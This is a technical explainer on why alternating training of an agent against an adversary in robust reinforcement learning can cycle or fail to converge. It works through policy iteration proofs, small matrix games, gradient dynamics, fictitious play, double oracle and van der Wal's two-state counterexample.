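# Why Alternating Training Against an Adversary Can Fail to Converge in Robust Reinforcement Learning

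## How an agent is trained against an adversary

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by acting, receiving a numerical reward, and adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Most agents learn in a simulator, and many fail when conditions change, for example when the floor is more slippery or a robot's limb is heavier than in the simulator. Robust reinforcement learning tries to produce agents that keep working under such changes. One common method adds a second learner, the adversary, which disturbs the agent during training and earns reward when the agent does badly. In this setup, the agent is called the protagonist.

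The agent and the adversary usually learn in turns. The training program freezes one, updates the other, and then swaps them. For a single learner, a procedure called policy iteration is proven to reach the best possible behaviour. The obvious extensions to two opposed learners lack such a proof, and some of them fail in games small enough to solve by hand. The problem starts at one step of the single-agent proof, so the proof is worth following in some detail.

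### The decision problem

Pinto and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced the method RARL. Hopper has four rigid links and three motorised joints. Its state is a list of eleven numbers, including joint angles and velocities, and its action is a choice of torque at each joint. After each action, the simulator computes the next state and a reward, which is high when the robot moves forward and stays upright. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

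The agent tries to maximise its discounted return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is the average return from following π, with one number for each starting state. When the next state depends only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process.

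The theory assumes finitely many states and actions, so that J(π) fits in a table. Hopper's states and actions are continuous, so neural networks replace the table, which introduces further difficulties.

### Policy iteration with one agent

Policy iteration alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Evaluation computes J(π), the value of each state under the current policy π, by solving a system of linear equations, one per state. Improvement then picks, in each state, the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state, using the values in J(π). These choices form a new policy π′, which the procedure evaluates next.

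For any table of values V, let B(V; π) be the table that gives, for each state, the expected value of the reward for one step under π plus γ times V at the next state. The Bellman operator T produces the table TV in the same way, but uses the best action in every state instead of the actions of π. The value of a policy satisfies J(π) = B(J(π); π), and the optimal value J* satisfies J* = TJ*.

Convergence depends on two properties. The first is that T is a contraction, which means that if two tables differ by at most δ in any state, they differ by at most γδ after one application of T. This holds because the rewards are the same for both tables, γ shrinks the difference between their values, and taking the best action in each state cannot increase that difference. Applying T repeatedly therefore brings any table closer to a single fixed point, J*. At γ = 0.9, forty-four applications cut the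 error a hundredfold. Repeating T in this way is an algorithm called value iteration, which is slow when γ is close to 1.

The other property is monotone improvement, which means that no round of policy iteration lowers the value in any state. Winnicki and Srikant (2023), in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, write out the standard argument, which in the present notation is one line:

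```
B(J(π); π′)  =  T J(π)  ≥  B(J(π); π)  =  J(π)
```

The equality on the left is the definition of π′. The inequality holds because T takes a maximum over all policies, and π is one of them. So using π′ for one step, followed by the old values, is at least as good as the old values. Higher values at the next state never lower the current value, so further steps of π′ cannot undo the gain. In the limit the values become J(π′), so J(π′) ≥ J(π) in every state.

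The same chain gives J(π′) ≥ TJ(π), so a round of policy iteration gets at least as close to J* as a round of value iteration starting from the same table. A single agent also needs only deterministic policies, of which there are finitely many. Every round that changes the values raises at least one of them and lowers none, so the procedure never returns to a discarded policy and stops at the optimum after finitely many rounds.

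### Adding the adversary

In RARL, a second network, the adversary, pushes Hopper's foot with a two-dimensional force. The formal model is a zero-sum Markov game. In each state s, the protagonist picks an action a and the adversary simultaneously picks an action b. The protagonist receives r(s, a, b), the adversary receives −r(s, a, b), and the next state depends on both actions. If the protagonist follows policy π and the adversary follows policy σ, the joint value J(π, σ) is the protagonist's expected discounted return.

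Fix either policy and the game becomes an ordinary Markov decision process for the other player. From the adversary's side, a Hopper with a fixed policy is one more piece of physics. The solution of that process is a best response: the π that maximises J(π, σ) for a given σ, or the σ that minimises it for a given π. An equilibrium, or saddle point, is a pair (π\*, σ\*) in which each policy is a best response to the other, so that

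```
J(π, σ*)  ≤  J(π*, σ*)  ≤  J(π*, σ)      for every π and σ
```

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that every discounted game with finitely many states and actions has such a pair, provided the players may randomise.

Robustness training aims to maximize the worst-case value W(π), the minimum of J(π, σ) over all adversary policies σ, rather than the joint value against the current adversary. Suppose the current adversary pushes Hopper only from the left. Hopper learns to lean left and the joint value rises, but the first push from the right knocks the robot over. The joint value was high because the adversary was poor. Pinto and colleagues train the adversary for this reason, since a protagonist facing a fixed one could overfit to it. The trained adversary is not expected to be present after deployment, but it stands in for modelling errors. Unexpectedly high friction, for instance, acts like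 an extra force against the direction of motion. W(π) is a lower bound on performance under every disturbance within the adversary's limits, including those that the current adversary has not found. The limits are needed, as Pinto and colleagues also note, because a sufficiently strong adversary can always prevent the protagonist from completing the task.

An equilibrium policy for the protagonist has the highest worst-case value available, which is why much of the theory aims at equilibria. *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* (Badger, Huang and Petrik, 2026) gives an approximate version for the closely related problem in which an adversarial nature picks transition probabilities from a permitted set: if neither side can gain more than ε by deviating, the protagonist's worst-case return is within 2ε of the best attainable. *Symmetric Policy Optimization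 for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Li, 2026) measures the distance from equilibrium by the duality gap, which is the largest value in any state of the protagonist's gain from switching to a best response plus the adversary's gain from doing the same. The gap is zero exactly at a saddle point, but a high joint value is not evidence that the gap is small.

The Bellman operator has a two-player version. For a table V and a state s, write down a matrix with a row for each protagonist action and a column for each adversary action, and enter in each cell

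```
r(s, a, b)  +  γ · (expected V at the next state)
```

This is a one-step game, and linear programming solves it. The entry of TV at s is the value of that game, with the protagonist maximising and the adversary minimising. *Distributed Asynchronous Policy Iteration for Sequential Zero-Sum Games and Minimax Control* (Bertsekas, 2021) shows that T is still a contraction. For any fixed pair of policies, looking one step ahead shrinks differences between value functions by a factor of γ, and taking the minimum or maximum cannot enlarge them. Value iteration therefore converges in games, as it does for one agent, but it is slow. On the larger games that Badger and colleagues timed, it took a median of 253 seconds, against 2.3 seconds for a two-player form of policy iteration that has no general guarantee of convergence.

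### Four training schemes

Hoffman and Karp gave their names to worst-case policy iteration:

```
repeat
    W ← W(π)                    # solve the adversary's whole problem, π fixed
    in every state s:
        π(s) ← protagonist's half of the solution
               of the one-step game built on W
```

The one-step game also yields a policy for the adversary, but the scheme discards it because the next evaluation computes the adversary's best response from scratch. Each evaluation therefore requires solving a complete Markov decision process. *Efficient exploration of zero-sum stochastic games* (2020) presents the scheme as a loop that calls a solver for such processes, which can be single-agent policy iteration, so one iterative procedure runs inside another. According to a result that Winnicki and Srikant cite, the number of decision processes to solve grows at least in proportion to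 1/(1 − γ) in the worst case.

Naive policy iteration, which Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed in 1969, removes the nested problem:

```
repeat
    V ← J(π, σ)                 # linear equations, both policies fixed
    in every state s:
        (π(s), σ(s)) ← solution of the one-step game built on V
```

Evaluation now takes no more computation than it does for a single agent. Bertsekas reports that in earlier computational studies this scheme was much faster than competing methods when it converged. It took 2.3 seconds in the timings above.

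Alternating best response dispenses with the one-step game:

```
repeat
    π ← policy that maximises J(π, σ)       # σ frozen
    σ ← policy that minimises J(π, σ)       # π frozen
```

When the adversary's turn ends, J(π, σ) equals W(π), so this scheme computes the same worst-case value as Hoffman and Karp's. The two differ in how the protagonist then updates its policy. In Hoffman and Karp's method, it plays a one-step game and has to choose an action that holds up against any response from the adversary. Here it optimises against a single σ, which stays fixed until the protagonist has finished. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes this scheme for an adversary that tampers with the agent's observations, and reports that it takes twice as many training steps.

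The last scheme takes small steps for both players:

```
repeat
    estimate J(π, σ) from simulated runs of the pair
    move the parameters of π a little uphill on J
    move the parameters of σ a little downhill on J
```

The parameters are typically the weights of neural networks, and the two updates may happen together or in turn. A more cautious variant, which Li counts among the standard policy-gradient methods, first finds the adversary's best response and then takes one gradient step for the protagonist. This variant again uses W(π) in place of J(π, σ), so it requires solving a decision process at every step.

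| Scheme | Value it computes | Fixed during evaluation | Fixed during the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case policy iteration | W(π) | Protagonist | Neither player, inside the one-step game |
| Naive policy iteration | J(π, σ) | Both players | Neither player, inside the one-step game |
| Alternating best response | Best value against the frozen opponent | The opponent | The opponent |
| Gradient steps by both | An estimate of J(π, σ) | Both players | Each player's slope treats the other as fixed |

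### What the papers call them

Papers use different names for this scheme, and some of the names have more than one meaning. *Hoffman–Karp* is a loose label, since *Policy iteration algorithm for zero-sum multichain stochastic games with mean payoff* (2012) credits Hoffman and Karp (1966) with the version for a class of average-reward games, and an independent paper by Denardo (1967) with the discounted version. Badger and colleagues also call the scheme *robust policy iteration*, while Ren, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothing Policy Iteration for Zero-sum Markov Games*, call it *asynchronous policy iteration*. Bertsekas uses "asynchronous" for a different algorithm, whose computation is spread over processors that update at different times. Ren and colleagues use the abbreviation SPI for a scheme that approximates the worst-case value, whereas Li uses it for one that works with the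 joint value plus a regularising term.

RARL is a confusing case because papers describe it differently. Pinto and colleagues present it as an alternating procedure that trains the protagonist for a set number of iterations while the adversary's parameters stay constant, then trains the adversary while the protagonist's stay constant, and repeats. *UACER* (2025), which builds on RARL, describes the procedure in the same way. But Ren and colleagues list RARL among the neural extensions of naive policy iteration.

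RARL shares features with both alternating best response and naive policy iteration. It follows the schedule of alternating best response, except that each phase ends after a fixed number of updates, whether or not the player has reached a best response. As in naive policy iteration, each phase estimates the return of the current pair. But RARL never solves a one-step game, which Pinto and colleagues avoid because of the computation it requires. With very long phases, RARL would become alternating best response, and with phases of a single update it would become gradient steps taken in turn. A theorem about naive policy iteration therefore does not automatically apply to RARL, although both methods evaluate the protagonist against its current opponent.

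### Cycling, erratic training and divergence

"Fails to converge" can mean at least three things. In cycling, the policies or values repeat or orbit without settling, but stay bounded. In erratic training, the outcome varies widely with the random seed (the number that fixes the initial weights and the random draws) or jumps around within one run with no visible pattern. In divergence, some parameter, value estimate or cost grows without limit.

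Papers often use "diverge" to mean "cycle". Winnicki and Srikant say van der Wal showed that naive policy iteration can diverge, but Bertsekas describes the algorithm as oscillating in that example, which has one state besides a terminal one. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, every exact discounted value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so no value in a finite table can grow without bound. This reasoning applies both to van der Wal's example and to the "divergence" that Ren and colleagues report for naive policy iteration in their table-based tests. True divergence requires something more, such as costs with no upper bound or a neural network trained on targets computed from its own estimates.

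Erratic training is harder to attribute to the adversary, because single-agent training can be erratic too. Pinto and colleagues observe that on some hard tasks only a small fraction of ordinary single-agent runs ends in a stable walk, and that adding an adversary made results more consistent across seeds. Later papers tend to report the opposite. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) lists instability among RARL's known problems, even in simple linear control systems. *UACER* attributes it to "concurrent policy updates", an odd explanation given that one player is always frozen while the other trains. The training curve does not settle the question, because the joint value drops whenever the adversary improves, and such a drop looks much like noise or part of a cycle. Measuring W(π) at intervals, by training a fresh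 adversary against a frozen protagonist, is more informative but takes considerably more computation.

### Where the single-agent proof breaks

Adding an adversary preserves the contraction property but not monotone improvement, at least for naive policy iteration. The single-agent proof needs TJ(π) ≥ J(π), which holds because T only maximises. In the game, T maximises over the protagonist's choices and minimises over the adversary's. The maximum raises entries and the minimum lowers them, so TJ(π, σ) can be above J(π, σ) in some states and below it in others. Further steps then have no order to preserve, so policy iteration could return to a pair of policies it has discarded. Badger and colleagues trace several incorrect convergence proofs in the literature to this loss of monotonicity.

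Worst-case policy iteration gets the inequality back by changing the table that goes into T:

```
T W(π)  =  max over π′ of  min over σ of  B(W(π); π′, σ)
        ≥  min over σ of  B(W(π); π, σ)  =  W(π)
```

The minimum over σ now appears on both sides, so the step from the upper line to the lower is again a maximum over the protagonist's policies, which include π. The rest of the single-agent argument still holds, except for the guarantee that training stops after finitely many rounds. When the players move simultaneously, the protagonist may need a randomised policy. There are infinitely many of these, so in general training converges only in the limit.

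Bertsekas explains the same failure geometrically. Naive policy iteration is a form of Newton's method for solving V = TV. Each step replaces T with its linear approximation at the current table and solves the resulting linear equation. With one maximising agent, each entry of TV is a maximum of linear functions of V, so it is convex and Newton's method converges from any starting point. With two players, an entry may be neither convex nor concave, and the iterates can jump back and forth across the solution.

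In alternating best response, each half of a round is a single-agent problem, so the single-agent proof of improvement still applies to it. The protagonist's value rises as it trains against a frozen adversary, then falls when the adversary takes its turn. The proof does not cover a full round, and in particular does not guarantee that the worst-case value W(π) rises, because a best response to one adversary policy σ can do worse than the previous policy against every other σ.

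Gradient steps do not use T. A small enough uphill step by the protagonist raises J if the adversary stays fixed, but the adversary changes too. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* notes, citing earlier work, that with neural networks J is generally not concave in the protagonist's parameters or convex in the adversary's. A pair of parameter settings where both gradients are zero therefore need not be an equilibrium.

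None of this proves that a given scheme fails, which would require finding a game in which it does not converge. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak showed that their scheme converges under restrictive conditions, and Winnicki and Srikant cite a 2020 result by Daskalakis and colleagues in which two players reach an equilibrium by independently following their own policy gradients.

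## A small matrix game in which exact best responses cycle

The simplest zero-sum Markov game has one state and ends after one move. A small payoff table describes it completely, so the worst-case value W of each policy is easy to compute by hand.

In matching pennies, the protagonist and the adversary each choose heads or tails. The protagonist wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose the protagonist starts with heads. The adversary's best response is tails, so the protagonist moves to tails, the adversary moves to heads, and the protagonist moves back to heads. Alternating best response repeats this loop forever, because in every pair of deterministic choices one player gains by switching. At the only equilibrium, both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. Alternating best response never reaches it from a deterministic start, because the best response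 to a deterministic choice in this game is always deterministic.

### A deterministic equilibrium that training misses

Best responses can cycle even when neither player needs to randomise. The following game, constructed for this report, has a deterministic equilibrium. The entries are payoffs to the protagonist, who picks the row.

| | X | Y | Z | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
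| **B** | −2 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| **C** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The pair (C, Z) is an equilibrium with value 0. Against Z, the protagonist gets −1 from A or B and 0 from C, so C is the best response. Against C, the adversary concedes 1 with X or Y and 0 with Z, so Z is the best response. This equilibrium is unique because any weight on A or B makes the protagonist's payoff against Z negative, and any weight on X or Y lets the protagonist get a positive payoff by playing C.

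Alternating best response from A goes as follows:

```
A fixed:  adversary compares     ( 2, −2, −1)  and picks Y    payoff −2
Y fixed:  protagonist compares   (−2,  2,  1)  and picks B    payoff  2
B fixed:  adversary compares     (−2,  2, −1)  and picks X    payoff −2
X fixed:  protagonist compares   ( 2, −2,  1)  and picks A    payoff  2
```

The sequence A, Y, B, X then repeats forever. Both players optimise exactly and no step involves a tie, so neither estimation error nor tie-breaking causes the cycle. The protagonist never chooses C because C earns 1 against the current opponent, while A or B earns 2. Similarly, the adversary never chooses Z because X or Y does better against the current protagonist. The joint value alternates between −2 and 2, and A and B both have a worst-case value of −2.

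A best response can also make the protagonist less robust. Suppose training starts from C against an adversary that plays X, and the protagonist moves first. The protagonist switches to A, which raises its payoff against X from 1 to 2 but lowers its worst-case value from 0 to −2. Because W does not rise steadily, the procedure can return to a policy it has discarded. Worst-case and naive policy iteration both avoid this particular problem. Since the game lasts one move, their one-step game is the whole table, and they find (C, Z) in a single round.

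Cycles of this kind are common. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) counts them across all two-player games in table form and finds that they come to dominate as the number of moves grows and as the players' payoffs become more opposed. Zero-sum games are the extreme case of opposed payoffs. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2021) proves that when players take turns in a fixed order, best responses reach a deterministic equilibrium in a vanishingly small fraction of large games. A random order of play reaches one in almost all large games that have one, but it does not help when there are only two players, because a player that moves twice in a row repeats its choice and the same sequence of policies unfolds more slowly.

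### Small steps on f(x, y) = xy

Smaller updates might seem a natural remedy, since a best response jumps from one extreme to the other. In matching pennies, let the protagonist play heads with probability p and the adversary with probability q. The expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), so with x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1 the game becomes f(x, y) = xy. The protagonist raises f by changing x, the adversary lowers it by changing y, and the equilibrium is (0, 0). The slope of f is y in the x direction and x in the y direction, which gives two versions of the gradient method with step size η:

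```
simultaneous:   x′ = x + ηy        y′ = y − ηx
alternating:    x′ = x + ηy        y′ = y − ηx′
```

Squaring and adding the two simultaneous updates gives x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²), because the cross terms cancel. Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²). At η = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of about 1.64 over 100 steps and about 145 over 1,000. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) proves this and contrasts it with the alternating version, which stays bounded but does not approach the equilibrium.

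Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, explain why the alternating version behaves differently. With equal step sizes, x² + y² + ηxy stays constant, so the iterates remain on an ellipse around the equilibrium. At η = 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium never differs from its starting value by more than about 5 per cent, and one lap takes about 63 rounds. For games with more dimensions, Bailey and colleagues prove that, from almost every starting point, the iterates return arbitrarily close to that point infinitely often.

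If x and y can take any value, the simultaneous version diverges in the strict sense. In matching pennies they must stay between −1 and 1, so the same updates spiral outwards until they reach those limits and then keep circling. Bailey and colleagues report an earlier proof by Bailey and Piliouras that a broad family of methods, including gradient descent, "diverge away from the Nash equilibrium" in zero-sum games at any step size. When the policies are probabilities, diverging in this sense means only moving away from the equilibrium.

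In RARL, each player trains for a long phase while the other is frozen. With y frozen, n gradient steps move x by nηy, so a phase of n steps equals one alternating step of size nη. Alternating updates stay on an ellipse only if the step size is below 2. At η = 0.1, phases of 20 or more steps break this condition, and in matching pennies x and y then reach the ends of their allowed ranges. With long enough phases, each player ends its turn at a deterministic policy, as in alternating best response.

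### Averaging over past opponents

The orbit on the ellipse encloses the equilibrium, so the average of the points along it lies close to the equilibrium even though the points do not. For the objective xy, Gidel and colleagues show that the average of the alternating iterates approaches (0, 0) at a rate of 1/t, where t is the number of rounds. The average of the simultaneous iterates grows without bound, so averaging only helps if the iterates stay bounded.

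In *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) extend the 1/t rate to matrix games in which some equilibrium gives every action a positive probability, such as matching pennies. They prove the rate only locally for games without such an equilibrium, which include the 3×3 game because its equilibrium uses only C and Z.

Averaging also fixes the problem with best responses. In fictitious play, which George Brown described in a 1949 report and a 1951 paper, each player best responds to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. In modern textbooks, the players usually update at the same time, but in Brown's version they alternate (Berger, 2007, *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*). Brown's version therefore differs from alternating best response only in that each player responds to the opponent's average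 play instead of its latest strategy.

That difference is enough to solve the 3×3 game. The protagonist starts with A, the adversary answers with Y, and the protagonist answers with B, as before. The adversary now faces an even mixture of A and B, against which X and Y each concede 0 on average and Z concedes −1, so it picks Z. Against an even mixture of Y and Z, the protagonist gets 0.5 from either B or C. If it breaks the tie in favour of C, it plays C in every later round and the adversary plays Z. After t rounds the average protagonist has a worst-case value of −2/t, which is −0.02 at t = 100. (If the tie goes to B, the switch to C comes one round later.)

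Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the worst-case value of the average protagonist approaches the value of the game in every finite zero-sum table, whether the players update together or in turn. Her proof uses induction on the size of the table. It divides the run into long blocks and tracks the number of rounds times the gap between what the two average policies guarantee. If some row or column is never a best response during a block, play in that block amounts to play on a smaller table, where the induction hypothesis limits how fast this quantity grows. If every row and column is a best response at some point in the block, the running totals are all close together at the end, because none can change much within one block. The quantity is then at most four times the largest entry times the block length. In both cases, dividing by the number of rounds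 shows that the gap goes to zero.

Robinson's theorem guarantees that the average policy converges, but it does not guarantee this in general for the latest policy. The latest policies settle in the 3×3 game, but in matching pennies each one is deterministic while the average approaches half and half, so both players keep switching forever. To use the average, a robot would draw one stored policy at random at the start of each episode and follow it to the end. Averaging the weights of the stored neural networks would produce a different, untested policy. The guarantee applies to the mean over many draws, so a particular draw can still do badly. The theorem also requires a zero-sum game, so it does not cover an adversary trained on anything other than the negative of the protagonist's reward. Berger recalls a non-zero-sum 3×3 game by Lloyd Shapley in which the averages never converge.

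Fictitious play can also be very slow. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that its duality gap always shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, a rate at which a tenfold smaller gap takes a hundred times as many rounds. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) refuted the conjecture, but its example relied on ties being broken in the way that slows convergence most. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono, 2019) proved Karlin's rate for a class of games that includes matching pennies, provided that the players break ties by a fixed rule. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gave a 10×10 game in which the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3), however ties are broken. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026)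 then built a game for every whole number k ≥ 2 in which the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/k). The game for k = 8 has 76 actions per player, and reducing its gap tenfold takes about a hundred million times as many rounds. In reinforcement learning, each round means training a policy to a best response.

### Double oracle and PSRO

Fictitious play gives every past opponent equal weight, including the poor ones from early in training, whereas double oracle chooses the weights by solving a game. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) developed double oracle for a robot that plans a path while an adversary decides where to place sensors. Each player keeps a set of policies. In every round, the algorithm finds an equilibrium of the game restricted to those sets. It then computes each player's best response, among all possible policies,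 to the opponent's equilibrium mixture and adds that response to the player's set.

In the 3×3 game, double oracle starts from A and Y, then adds B and then X. The restricted game is now matching pennies with doubled stakes, and in its equilibrium each player mixes their two actions evenly. The best responses to those mixtures are C and Z, and the equilibrium of the next restricted game is (C, Z).

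Double oracle always finishes in a finite game, because in the worst case it adds every policy. This guarantee means little in a multi-step game, where 100 states and three actions already give 3¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) prove in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that double oracle can need exponentially many rounds in multi-step games with partial observation, no matter how it breaks ties.

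Double oracle also does not improve the protagonist in every round. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) shows that the restricted equilibrium can become easier to exploit from one round to the next, because it is computed only against opponents already in the set. The paper's variant chooses each player's mixture against an unrestricted opponent. The protagonist then always has the mixture of its stored policies with the highest worst-case value, and that value cannot fall because the set only grows. However, choosing the mixture now involves a search over all adversaries.

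Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) replace the exact best response with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi et al., 2017) introduced the method and showed that several older methods are special cases that differ only in how they weight the stored opponents.

| Method | Weights on stored opponents | Protagonist in the 3×3 game, from A |
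|---|---|---|
| Alternating best response | All on the newest | A, B, A, B, … |
| Fictitious play | Equal | A, B, C, C, … (tie broken towards C) |
| Double oracle | Equilibrium of the restricted game | A, B, even mix of A and B, C |

*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) applies PSRO to robustness training, partly because PSRO can run as a layer on top of existing reinforcement-learning software. Training against a population of adversaries in a robot simulator uses the same idea on a smaller scale.

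All these methods have to store the opponents and train against them. For two players with 50 policies each, PSRO needs a table of 2,500 average payoffs, which it estimates by simulating every pairing, and one more policy on each side adds 101 entries. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies this simulation as the main computational bottleneck. Training also takes a lot of computation. Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021) observe in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* that the learner cannot see which opponent it has drawn, so the same action leads to widely varying results. One of their variants trains only against the newest opponent and reuses the results of earlier training against the others. They report equal or better solutions with substantially less simulation.

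Dropping the old opponents altogether brings back the original failure, and neural networks add another cause, forgetting. Qin, Pang and Yu (2019) note in *Improving Fictitious Play Reinforcement Learning with Expanding Models* that each update changes all of a network's weights, so a protagonist trained against a new opponent can start losing to opponents it used to beat. Cycling doesn't require forgetting, since B loses to X in the 3×3 game even with perfect optimisation. But forgetting can cause similar fluctuations in games where a single policy could have beaten both opponents. The cautious gradient variant, which fully retrains the adversary before each protagonist step, needs no stored opponents.

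### Looking ahead before each step

Another family of methods changes the gradient step so that the latest policies converge, which makes averaging unnecessary. The extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, takes a trial step, measures the gradients at the trial point, and then applies them from the original point. On xy this gives

```
trial:    x̃ = x + ηy        ỹ = y − ηx
update:   x′ = x + ηỹ       y′ = y − ηx̃
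```

On the circle around the equilibrium, an ordinary gradient step follows the tangent and so lands outside the circle. The gradients at the trial point are turned slightly inwards. Gidel and colleagues show that each update multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 for any η between 0 and 1. At η = 0.1, 100 updates reduce the distance to about 61 per cent of its starting value, whereas simultaneous steps increase it to 164 per cent.

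Each update needs two sets of gradients, which in reinforcement learning means two batches of simulated episodes. The optimistic gradient method, which *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) traces to Popov in 1980, avoids the second batch. It estimates the next gradient as twice the current gradient minus the previous one, and moves by that estimate.

Recent work gives rates for last-iterate convergence, meaning convergence of the latest policies rather than their average. *Characterizing Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) cites a rate of 1/√T for the extragradient method after T updates, slower than the 1/T rate of its average. Another method, optimistic multiplicative weights, rescales the probability of each action according to its payoff. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026) reports a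 2026 proof by Orabona that the method's latest policies converge, at a small enough constant step size, whenever the payoff is concave for the maximising player and convex for the minimising one. But *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) cites a lower bound by Cai and colleagues showing that this convergence can be arbitrarily slow, while the average keeps its 1/T rate. According to *Optimism Without Regularization* (2025), slow convergence can occur even in games with two actions per player.

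Neural policies generally lack the concave and convex shape these proofs assume. Gidel and colleagues tried averaging and extrapolation on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. This improved two standard scores of image quality by 4 to 6 per cent over an earlier method. The result is some evidence that the corrections help with neural networks, but image scores do not measure distance from an equilibrium.

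## A two-state game in which policy iteration oscillates

The 3×3 game ends after one move, so naive policy iteration could solve it at once. In a longer game, naive policy iteration also relies on an estimate V of future rewards, computed from the current pair of policies. In 1978, van der Wal published a small game in which this estimate is wrong in every round and the method alternates forever between two pairs of policies. His example contradicted a convergence proof that Rao, Chandrasekaran and Nair had published in 1973.

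### The game

All decisions take place in state 1. State 2 is the end of the game and is worth 0. The discount factor is 3/4, and each player has two actions:

| | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|
| **a1** | pays 3, play continues | pays 6, play ends with probability 2/3 |
| **a2** | pays 2, play continues | pays 1, play continues |

The value table V has only one unknown entry, the value of state 1, so V is a single number here. The one-step game built on V is

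```
              u1               u2
a1       3 + 0.75 V       6 + 0.25 V
a2       2 + 0.75 V       1 + 0.75 V
```

The entry for (a1, u2) contains 0.25 V because play continues with probability 1/3, and 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4.

If each player repeats one action for the whole game, an action pair that yields r on every move and never ends the game has value r/(1 − 0.75) = 4r. The pair (a1, u2) has value 6/(1 − 0.25) = 8.

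| Joint value | u1 | u2 | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| **a2** | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The protagonist does better with a1 whichever action the adversary takes, and the adversary does better with u2. The equilibrium is therefore (a1, u2), with value 8. Ren and colleagues, who use the same game with all rewards negated, report the equilibrium value as 1.0, but their calculations give −8.

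### The oscillation

Naive policy iteration, started from (a1, u1), runs as follows:

```
pair (a1, u1)    V = 12    one-step game   12    9     solution (a2, u2)

11   10

pair (a2, u2)    V = 4     one-step game    6    7     solution (a1, u1)

5    4
```

In the first one-step game, a2 is the best reply to u2 (10 against 9) and u2 is the best reply to a2 (10 against 11). In the second, a1 is the best reply to u1 (6 against 5) and u1 is the best reply to a1 (6 against 7). The third pair is the same as the first, so the value alternates between 12 and 4 forever. There are no ties, so small changes to the payoffs don't stop the oscillation. The oscillation also doesn't involve randomisation, because every one-step game along the way has a deterministic solution.

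At V = 12, continuing the game looks valuable. The pair (a1, u2) gives the protagonist a reward of 6 at once but usually ends the game, so the protagonist switches to a2 to keep playing. However, continuing is worth 12 only if the adversary keeps playing u1, and the adversary switches to u2 in the same update. Against u2, the protagonist collects 1 per move, which is worth 4 in total. At V = 4, the protagonist loses little if the game ends early, so the immediate reward of 6 matters more. The adversary returns to u1 to avoid giving that reward, and the protagonist returns to a1.

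The protagonist's equilibrium policy a1 appears in every other round, and the scheme discards it each time. The joint values don't indicate that a1 is worth keeping. When the joint value is 12, the next protagonist policy is a2, which guarantees only 4. One round later the joint value is 4, and the next policy is a1, which guarantees 8. The joint value is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on what the next policy guarantees, and the scheme does not improve monotonically.

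### Other schemes on the same game

Worst-case policy iteration, started from the worse protagonist policy a2, settles on a1 after one update:

```
a2    W = min(8, 4)  = 4    one-step game    6   7     new protagonist a1

5   4

a1    W = min(12, 8) = 8    one-step game    9   8     protagonist stays a1

8   7
```

Naive policy iteration solved the same one-step game on 4, and the solution is again a1 paired with u1. Worst-case policy iteration differs only in that it discards u1 and computes the adversary's best response to a1, which is u2. This change stops the oscillation. The values satisfy the inequalities from the monotonicity proof, with W(a2) = 4 ≤ TW(a2) = 6 ≤ W(a1) = 8.

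Alternating best response also converges here, after one turn by each player from any starting pair. The protagonist's best response to u1, u2 or any random mixture of them is a1, and the adversary's best response to any protagonist policy is u2. Small gradient steps by both players converge too, because J always rises with the probability of a1 and falls with the probability of u2.

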